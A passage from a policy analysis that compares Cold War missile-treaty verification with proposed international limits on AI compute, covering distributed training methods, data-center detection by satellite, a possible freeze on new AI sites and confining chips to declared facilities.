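| Serial numbers in the data base | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| Launchers displayed on request | Up to seven requests a year | None |
| Exercise dispersals | Notices and later inspections | Neither |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |

The end of portal monitoring was the largest loss. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end it, and Russia refused when the Obama administration tried to bring it back, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Russia no longer had monitors in the United States, so renewing the arrangement would have put the burden on Russia alone. On October 21, 2009, the two governments signed an agreement on closing the American monitoring post in Russia (text in Scoop's *Start Follow-On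 Negotiations, Geneva*, 2009). The monitors left that December.

Critics of New START pointed out that Russia would supply the serial numbers itself, and that without monitors to record them at the factory gate, the Americans could not be sure each number belonged to only one missile. They also warned that extra missiles might join the force after an exercise, since nobody would inspect the bases afterward. The treaty's defenders answered that Russia was building few missiles, that inspectors would still check the numbers at bases, and that the Americans had already counted the existing force for 15 years. In 2010 the defenders probably had the better argument, but it depended on a count that would become less useful as new missiles replaced old ones.

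New START allowed fewer inspections than START I, 18 instead of 28, but combined visits partly made up for the drop. On ten of the 18, inspectors could check both the number of missiles and the warheads on one of them, which had taken two visits under START I. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per site as before. That is true only if each combined visit counts as two, which gives 28 inspections for 35 Russian sites, or 0.8 per site, compared with 28 for 70 sites under START I, or 0.4. If each visit counts once, the rate rose from 0.4 to about 0.5.

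Both governments used their inspection rights. In the first 11 months, the Americans made 16 inspections and the Russians 17, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notices. By October of the second year, the Americans had made 14 of their 18 allotted inspections and the Russians 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

### From suspension to expiry

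Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the State Department announced on January 31, 2023, that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, and President Vladimir Putin said three weeks later that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia stopped sending data and notices, and the United States soon withheld most of its own.

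According to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the department could not give details of Russia's totals or reductions without Russian data. The United States still had satellites, and Russia had promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but Russia's notices had been one of the main U.S. sources on the weapons Russia was eliminating or converting.

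New START expired in February 2026. In June the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute critical of Russia's arms control record, wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing the treaty's limits. Any such compliance was voluntary, and neither government had to send the other data on its forces or admit inspectors. Each could still watch the other's forces with its own satellites. The separate 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches did not lapse with New START, and Russia had said in 2023 that it would continue to follow it.

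In 2011 the Congressional Research Service expected the START I data to stay useful for as long as the weapons of that period remained in service. Russia has since replaced nearly all of its SS-25s, and most of its current mobile missiles left Votkinsk after American monitoring there ended.

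## How frontier compute can be dispersed or moved

An owner can disperse AI compute by building more sites, moving chips between them, or splitting one training job across several. A limit on building sites would resemble the silo freeze, and a limit on moving chips would resemble START I's relocation rules.

### Building more sites

Companies already have a commercial reason to build in several places, because few locations can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI looked for American gas power plants that are often idle, and the one with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, could offer about 800 megawatts. Its paper, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, sketches a 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Those particular plants probably aren't available, but the exercise suggests that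 a company could find the power if it accepted many sites.

The electricity grid also gives companies a reason to spread compute across sites. Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and utilities are reluctant to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. But each extra site needs its own permits, workers and materials. Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single campuses up to about a gigawatt, and to spread out when they want more than 10 gigawatts.

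Data centers become harder to find below 100 megawatts, so a state that wanted to avoid attention could divide a one-gigawatt cluster into 12 sites of about 83 megawatts each. Epoch AI's figures imply about 196 kilowatts of site power for each rack (the cabinet that holds the chips), so each site could power about 425 racks.

Companies can also build faster than the roughly two years that a very large site takes on empty land. Elon Musk's AI company xAI says it needed 122 days to turn a disused appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, and another 92 days to double it. Meta has put AI servers in weatherproof tents to save construction time. These shortcuts reduce the work on foundations and walls, but the electrical and cooling equipment, most of which sits outdoors, must still be installed. Colossus initially relied on generators at the site because the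 grid connection was not ready.

### Containers, mines and satellites

Some companies sell data centers that can be delivered by truck. Armada, a San Francisco startup, raised $131 million in 2025 and announced a containerized model of about a megawatt. At the same 196 kilowatts per rack, each unit would support about five racks. An owner would need roughly 1,000 units to match a gigawatt campus, and each would need a power supply. Containers could suit an owner who wants to run models in many places, but they are an awkward way to assemble frontier compute.

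Data centers can also be underground. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies an old mine and houses the country's national supercomputer, Olivia, which has 304 Nvidia AI chips. That is about a thousandth of the capacity of the largest AI site in June 2025. The tunnels already existed, so Lefdal's owners avoided the slow construction that Hendrycks and colleagues expect of a purpose-built bunker.

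The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. Six months earlier, the Chinese company ADA Space and its partner Zhejiang Lab had launched 12 computing satellites with a combined speed of about five quadrillion operations per second, which two or three H100s could match. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Power is one obstacle to larger systems. The International Space Station's original solar arrays could produce at most about 120 kilowatts, roughly what a single modern AI rack uses. Radar can track satellites, so they would be poor places to hide compute, but inspectors could not easily visit them.

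### Moving the chips

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips so closely that software can treat them as one large processor. It weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, roughly as much electricity as 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pipes carry liquid coolant to the chips. A newer version, the GB300, draws somewhat more power.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 racks weighing 1,900 tonnes in total, light enough to move in 139 truckloads of ten racks each. Arranging a destination is harder because the site would need about 270 megawatts of power, with pipes, pumps and network cables already in place.

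In December 2022, Elon Musk decided to empty a Twitter data center in Sacramento that held about 5,200 racks. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, managers said the job would take six to nine months. Musk's crew moved more than 700 racks in three days. The previous record at the building was 30 in a month. Twitter's service was unstable for weeks afterward, and Musk later called the shutdown a mistake.

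At that pace, 1,390 racks could leave a building in six days. Installing them would take longer. xAI says it began training at Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived, though it was still adding chips then. A well-prepared owner might therefore move a 100,000-chip cluster and start using it again in about a month, close to the 25 days that START I allowed for relocating a missile launcher. The move could take several times longer, because Twitter's racks held ordinary servers and lacked the plumbing and dense cabling of an AI rack.

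The owner would also lose money while the chips were idle. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $3 million per rack, the cluster cost about $4.2 billion. If it stays useful for five years, a month of downtime wastes about $70 million. A company would be reluctant to lose that much often, but a government that expected an air strike would probably accept the loss.

A missile truck could hide in a forest and still launch its missile, but an AI rack can't compute until it is connected to power and coolant. Moving chips is therefore useful only between prepared sites, which leaves an outside observer fewer places to watch. The chips themselves are harder to track, and verifying their location is a separate technical problem.

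### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Dividing a training job means that chips in different places work on the same model at the same time. The simplest way to do this, called data parallelism, gives every site a full copy of the model. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The sites divide a large batch of training data among themselves.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy and calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights). Each number shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors.
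3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy, so that the copies are again identical.

If the sites skipped the exchange, after thousands of steps the owner would have several different models, each trained on only part of the data. Averaging very different models usually gives a bad one, so the chips keep synchronizing. In a conventional run, they update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

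The amount of data that sites must exchange during training grows with the size of the model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if it had been trained across sites linked by ordinary home connections, with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would have taken about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

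Large companies avoid this with private fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network trains a model with 72 trillion parameters and takes about five seconds per batch. To keep the delay under 5 percent, the sites must finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. The signal needs about 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800 km network. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires six million gigabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Laying the cable and buying the switches would cost about $410 million, compared with around $90 billion for the data centers, excluding chips.

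### Synchronizing less often

The other solution is to exchange less data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies, use the result to update the shared starting model, and begin again from there. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100.

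Later versions removed other bottlenecks. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces, so the traffic is steady instead of bursty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also stops the sites from waiting for one another. A central program collects whatever pieces have arrived, merges them and sends the result back while the sites keep training. In the paper's tests, each site exchanged one of 24 pieces at every step, so the whole model was exchanged once every 24 steps.

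They also calculated the link speed each method would need for the chips to spend 95 percent of their time computing. The figures below are in gigabits per second and assume a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps.

| Method | Two data centers | Eight data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with compressed updates | 0.49 | 0.84 |

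With eight data centers, synchronizing less often reduces the required network speed by a factor of 60, and compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by nearly another factor of four. The comparison depends on the pace of training. If each step took five seconds, ordinary training would need only 40 gigabits per second.

Decoupled DiLoCo mostly preserved model quality. With a 9-billion-parameter model trained across eight groups of chips, it averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on tests with images, against 56.2. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight. These models are tiny by frontier standards. Douillard and colleagues found that the method improves relative to ordinary training as models and training runs grow, and they expect this to continue, but that is an extrapolation.

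### One link between two sites

Suppose two sites 1,100 km apart train a one-trillion-parameter model, and each step takes five seconds. Each gradient has a trillion 16-bit numbers, so each site has to send the other 16 terabits per step.

If the chips wait for the exchange and the owner accepts a 5 percent delay, the exchange must finish in 0.25 seconds. A round trip through the fiber takes about 0.011 seconds, so the link must carry 16 terabits in each direction in the remaining 0.239 seconds, or about 67 terabits per second. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers can carry 51 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough. If the owner had to bury a new cable, the digging would cost about $58 million at Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per km.

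If the sites synchronize over 24 steps and keep computing while the data moves, they have 120 seconds to send the same 16 terabits, so the link needs to carry 133 gigabits per second. Compressing each number to 4 bits reduces that to 33 gigabits per second, about 2,000 times less than the original figure and a small fraction of what one pair of fibers can carry. An owner could probably rent that capacity on an existing cable instead of laying a new one.

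### Training across company sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems these training methods create, distinguishes large companies that join their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies have far more chips. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby data center buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

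Microsoft has gone furthest in building distant data centers that can work together. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Each site has hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager at the company described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job." A private fiber network connects the sites, and Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft laid about 120,000 miles of new fiber for it in a year. But the network also lets Microsoft shift many smaller jobs between sites, as Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains, so the link doesn't prove that any particular model trained in both places.

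*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a more informative test, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The job ran at about the same speed as one in a single data center and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The paper acknowledges that nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the ordinary run, as a company would for a serious project, so the second comparison overstates the method's advantage.

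Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to make training more reliable. In ordinary training, one broken chip can halt all the others. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations at that scale, ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with the chips split into eight groups. In real tests, training continued after the researchers shut down whole groups of chips.

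A company might therefore adopt this method without considering treaties or air strikes, but the method would also let seven of eight sites keep training if a missile destroyed the other one.

### Training over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet-wide training run with a detailed public record. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, though at most 20 contributed to any one update. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so a full round used about 160 chips, roughly the number in two GB200 racks. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5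 percent of the time.

The paper gives link speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds. Each participant sent one value in 64, at 14 bits each, or about 16 gigabits. Downloading the updates of 19 others would then have taken about ten minutes. The numbers would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast. In that case the participants had connections that are common in data centers but rare in homes.

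Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). Matching Llama 2 shows that the method works, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant-72B is nowhere near the frontier. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4.

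Others have claimed bigger or broader runs. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1-gigabit-per-second connections. The parameter count doesn't indicate how long the training lasted, and the company said it was only starting a fully public retraining when it issued the release. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of such projects, describes a June 2026 run in which the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed chips, some of them in gaming computers.

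Epoch AI found that the computing power behind the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will hold. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein-research network Folding@home, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but about 25 times too little for Grok 4. Using the Bitcoin network as a more generous comparison, Epoch AI thinks today's training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. It concludes that they probably won't reach frontier levels of compute this decade.

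Splitting training among many participants also wastes some compute. Research that Epoch AI cites found that going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase wasted the same share, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center, and 50 would need about twice as much. Google's tests with eight groups found a smaller loss, so these estimates may be too high.

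The penalty matters less to a government than to volunteers. A government already has the chips, so it wouldn't face the hardware shortage that keeps internet projects far from the frontier. It might accept double the cost to use 50 of its own sites.

Reinforcement learning, one of the most important kinds of training, barely needs the links between sites. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model toward the better ones. Separate computers can make the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that develops internet-wide training, did this with more than 800 computers for a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2. The computers making the attempts used about four times as much compute as those updating the model. Running a finished model for customers is even easier to divide, since different sites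 can answer different questions.

### What an outside observer would see

Building a new site takes months at best and often years, and much of the work happens outdoors. Moving a cluster could take about a month, and an observer might see a line of trucks and a prepared building at the destination. A company can add an existing site to a training job split across sites in minutes.

In the two-site example, a third site joining the training run would need the model and the running averages that guide its training, which together are about three times the size of the model, or 48 terabits. Under Google's method, it should receive them within 24 steps, or two minutes, to avoid holding up the others. A link of 400 gigabits per second would deliver the data in that time. By comparison, START I gave a state 18 hours to report that an operational dispersal had begun.

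Splitting a training job across sites adds no computing power to the owner's total, because each site would already have to hold suitable chips. It would mainly weaken limits on individual sites. If a treaty capped data centers at 100 megawatts, an owner could train one model across ten legal 100-megawatt sites much as it would on a one-gigawatt campus, with what seems a modest loss of efficiency. Satellite photographs of all ten would not reveal that they were working together.

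The missile agreements have no equivalent rule for a training job split between sites. The silo freeze restricted construction and START I restricted the movement of missiles, but splitting a job requires neither construction nor moving hardware, because the sites only exchange data over a cable. Dispersed missiles also remained separate weapons, so negotiators never had to consider whether launchers hundreds of miles apart amounted to one larger weapon.

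## A freeze on new AI sites

The silo freeze would be the easiest missile rule to copy for AI, because large data centers are as fixed and visible as silos. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, comes close to proposing such a freeze. It calls for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers they build. It argues that AI systems would need huge new capacity to start improving their own successors, so even a coarse limit would delay that step significantly.

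Researchers who study verification mostly favor other measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and its lists include caps on chip production but no freeze on construction. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), is a draft treaty that would gather chips into monitored facilities, with a monitoring threshold of 16 H100 chips. A construction freeze would work at a much larger scale, where an outsider can check compliance without entering the country.

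### What the freeze would cover

A freeze modeled on SALT I could have three clauses:

1. After an agreed date, neither state will start building an AI data center with more than 100 megawatts of IT power, or add halls that would take an existing site above that level.
2. Owners may finish any hall that already had complete foundations when the two governments signed.
3. Owners may maintain, modernize and replace the equipment inside existing halls.

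The 100-megawatt line is only an illustration. A lower line would cover more compute but also far more buildings. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use is that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. The 96 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 average about 157 megawatts each (15.1 gigawatts ÷ 96).

The text would have to specify whether its megawatt limit applies to the computers alone or to the whole site. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to a site's IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts for its computers may need 120 to 150 in total. Owners would also design sites to stay just within the limit. The Emirati company Khazna planned its data center at Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and a ban on sites of "more than 100" megawatts would not cover it.

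The wording on existing sites matters because companies often build one hall at a time. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 42 megawatts of IT power in June 2025 and 170 by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. One report suggests it could eventually have 50 buildings. A freeze that covered only new sites would let a campus like this grow indefinitely.

### When a site would begin to count

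SALT I exempted silos under "active construction" but barely defined the term. START I was more exact. Under the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, a new silo began to count once crews had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. The 12-month limit presumably kept a state from avoiding the count by leaving a little concrete unpoured. Once a silo counted, the treaty treated it as containing a missile, even if it was empty.

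A version for data centers could count a site once its foundations are complete, or 12 months after crews start clearing the land. It could also treat the site as full of chips from then on. This would account for empty data halls, which a state could otherwise keep as spare capacity to fill after leaving the agreement.

Most sites would count well before they opened. Epoch AI's timelines from construction to operation run from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). At Horinger, crews began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building began operating 20 months later, so the site would have counted under the 12-month limit eight months before it opened. The rule would fail for a site like xAI's Colossus, which the company fitted out in 122 days inside a disused factory, because there was no excavation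 to start the count. For conversions, the count would have to begin with something else, such as the arrival of large cooling units or a new substation.

Khazna's site in Ajman shows why the count should rely on satellite images rather than the owner's announcements. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this. The following April, the company said the building's steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from 18 days earlier, in which crews had not finished laying the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but a treaty can't depend on how a company uses a phrase.

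Deciding which unfinished sites to exempt is harder than deciding when a new site counts. Crews cleared the land for all three zones at Horinger at the same time, but by August 2026 they had not started Building 3. A freeze that began then and exempted every site with cleared land would have let Huawei put up Building 3 and perhaps much else. A freeze that exempted only halls with complete foundations would have banned Building 3.

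The silo freeze took effect five weeks after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. In that time, a company with enough equipment could clear land at dozens of sites. A data-center freeze would therefore need to prohibit any new clearing of land but exempt only sites that had reached a later stage of construction.

Even a strict exemption for sites already under construction would let capacity grow for some time. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is already being built, and in 2028 it should reach more than twice the power of today's largest site. A freeze signed in late 2026 would therefore have little effect on the largest sites until about 2028. Similarly, the Soviets went on to finish about 90 silos after 1972.

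### Finding and measuring the sites

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, their model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit. When the analysts could compare the model's estimates with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. They adjusted the model using some of these comparisons, so its errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

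Some errors have been much larger. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

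Power connections provide another check. The Federation of American Scientists compared a new substation at Colossus with one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. Because the two were about the same size, it inferred that the new one could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Scher and colleagues point out that the power lines serving aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much electricity as a very large data center, are visible even in public images. They think it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines.

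Permits can reveal plans before construction starts, but their usefulness varies by country. American companies usually need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and local governments often publish the applications. Outsiders can also compare these records with images of the sites. In April 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. Outsiders know less about Chinese plans. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to reconstruct the timeline from images, company disclosures and a local government announcement. China could therefore check an American freeze more easily than the United States could check a Chinese one.

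Epoch AI's overall margin of error matters most for a freeze. About 80 percent of its estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. If errors in each direction are equally likely, a site it estimates at 140 megawatts has about a 10 percent chance of being below the 100-megawatt line. An owner who built to 120 megawatts could exceed the limit with little risk that anyone could clearly prove it. A 500-megawatt project would be an obvious violation even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, and projects on that scale would worry a rival most.

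### Capacity that could stay hidden

Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute in early November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the rest probably isn't hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants would presumably find more.

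Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this on a computer program that recognized every data center above that size in their sample and missed four smaller ones, all of 3.2 megawatts or less. The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic and says images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch. Both could be right, because it is easier to recognize a data center in an image than to know which image to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

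If a state did try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the larger number would be difficult to hide. They also use production figures to calculate a rough upper limit. The industry has made about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, and a real one would almost certainly be much smaller.

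A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would hold only half a percent of all those chips and have about 9 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, the most powerful site in the world. But it would have more compute than all of Horinger. It would add little to the American total but a good deal to a Chinese program built around sites like Horinger.

Several measures could narrow the gap. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that states commit, as in START I, to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add visits to suspect buildings and records from companies that supply specialized data-center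 components. They expect that a well-hidden site would still be hard to find with these methods. Inspections would also make a freeze much less simple.

### New chips in old halls

The third clause of the data-center freeze would leave a loophole like the one that let the Soviets put larger missiles into permitted silos.

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its owner filled it with H100s in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 148 megawatts. The site therefore holds about 67,500 H100s (100 ÷ 148 × 100,000).

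Now suppose that the owner replaces all of them with a newer generation and keeps the same power. The gain depends on how fast compute per megawatt improves, and there are three ways to estimate it:

- Colossus had about 675 H100s per megawatt in 2024, by the calculation above. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s on 946 megawatts, or about 1,175 per megawatt. That is an improvement of about 1.3 times a year.
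- Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site doubles every 7 months and the record for power every 10. In a year, compute grows 3.28 times and power 2.30 times, so compute per megawatt grows about 1.43 times (3.28 ÷ 2.30).
- Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of about 1.6 times a year for the performance of chips per watt.

| Improvement per year | H100-equivalents after two years | After four years | Total gain |
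|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 115,000 | 190,000 | 2.9 times |
| 1.43 times | 140,000 | 280,000 | 4.2 times |
| 1.6 times | 175,000 | 440,000 | 6.6 times |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. After four years, the building would have roughly three to seven times its original compute. Under the middle estimate, it would almost match the record site of June 2025. It would need no new land or larger power connection, so pictures of the site might not change at all.

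The first estimate is probably
the most trustworthy of the three for a real refit, because it compares chips that companies actually installed.

 The other two reflect trends that may include planned sites or chips that few companies have yet.

The freeze would still slow the growth of compute at the largest site. If growth came only from better chips, improving at the middle rate, compute there would double about every 23 months instead of every 7, even if owners bought every new generation at once. Few owners would upgrade that often, because servers and networking account for about $26 billion of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for each gigawatt. Refilling a 100-megawatt site would cost about $2.6 billion, and the owner would save only the $1.2 billion that a new building would cost. Some older halls would also need new plumbing, since recent racks need liquid cooling.

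Under START I, a silo converted for a different type of missile counted as a launcher of the new type as soon as crews installed the missile or put the door back. A data-center agreement could likewise record the type of chip at each site and recalculate the site's compute after every refit. Unlike a silo without its door, an exchange of racks indoors isn't visible to satellites, so the agreement would need some way to check the chips themselves.

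### Arguments for a freeze

The main attraction of a freeze is that both governments could understand it and start checking compliance almost immediately. They would not have to agree on which AI models are dangerous or let foreigners near their chips. Their satellites already photograph the sites, and they could check the images for large-scale land clearing, which is hard to explain away.

A freeze could also allow time to negotiate a fuller agreement, as SALT I was supposed to do. Lengthening the doubling time from 7 months to almost two years would matter more if the most dangerous steps in AI need much larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so a fixed 100-megawatt threshold would give less protection each year.

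### Arguments against

The most serious objection is that a freeze would lock in the American lead. Four of the five largest AI sites by power are in the United States, and the fifth is in Malaysia. The Chinese site at Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in the United States. Each side kept an advantage under the 1972 freeze, because the Soviets had more launchers and the Americans were ahead in putting several warheads on each missile. A freeze on AI sites would leave China behind in both the number of large sites and the quality of its chips.

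Letting both countries replace chips without restriction would probably widen the gap between the United States and China. Horinger gets about 476 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with 1,175 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building, which will use a newer Huawei chip, implies only about 270 per megawatt, though the chip may be better in ways that peak speed does not measure. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times by 2028. A limit on additional gigawatts, like the one in the Continuations post, could prevent some of this widening by giving China a larger allowance, but the United States would then be agreeing to let China catch up.

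A freeze would also stop much construction unrelated to frontier AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. He was writing about sabotage, where such a mistake could start a war. Under a freeze, the same mistake would force a government to give up the cloud service. The freeze could even cover sites with no AI chips, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts.

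Outsiders can sometimes tell these uses apart. Epoch AI left one zone of the Horinger campus out of its AI estimates because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need. But cooling does not show what the chips are doing, so exempting civilian sites would require inspectors to confirm how each one was used.

A freeze that applied only to American and Chinese territory would leave another gap, because it would push new construction to countries like Malaysia, where companies from both sides could rent the new data centers. The Malaysian site, DayOne's campus at Johor Bahru, has 473 megawatts of IT power. The two governments could extend the ban to sites that their own companies build or rent abroad, but they would have to find out who was using each foreign data center, which is often secret even in the United States.

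The freeze would not restrict chips, just as SALT I did not restrict mobile launchers. After the refit in the worked example, the owner would have 67,500 used H100s, which still work and together need only 100 megawatts. They could legally sell the chips, send them abroad, or install them in ten existing 10-megawatt buildings and link those buildings into one training job.

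## Confining AI chips to declared sites

A freeze on construction would still let owners move chips between existing buildings. START I restricted similar movement by allowing mobile launchers only in declared areas or on certain kinds of trips. An equivalent rule for AI would require every chip to be at a site on an agreed list or on a reported trip between two such sites.

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban large training runs, but its article on chip locations could work without the ban. Each state would have 120 days to put every cluster above a certain size into facilities declared to a new international body.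 The state would also give that body a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations, serial numbers and network connections. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centers would stay where they are, so the moves would mostly involve clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips.

### The 16-chip line

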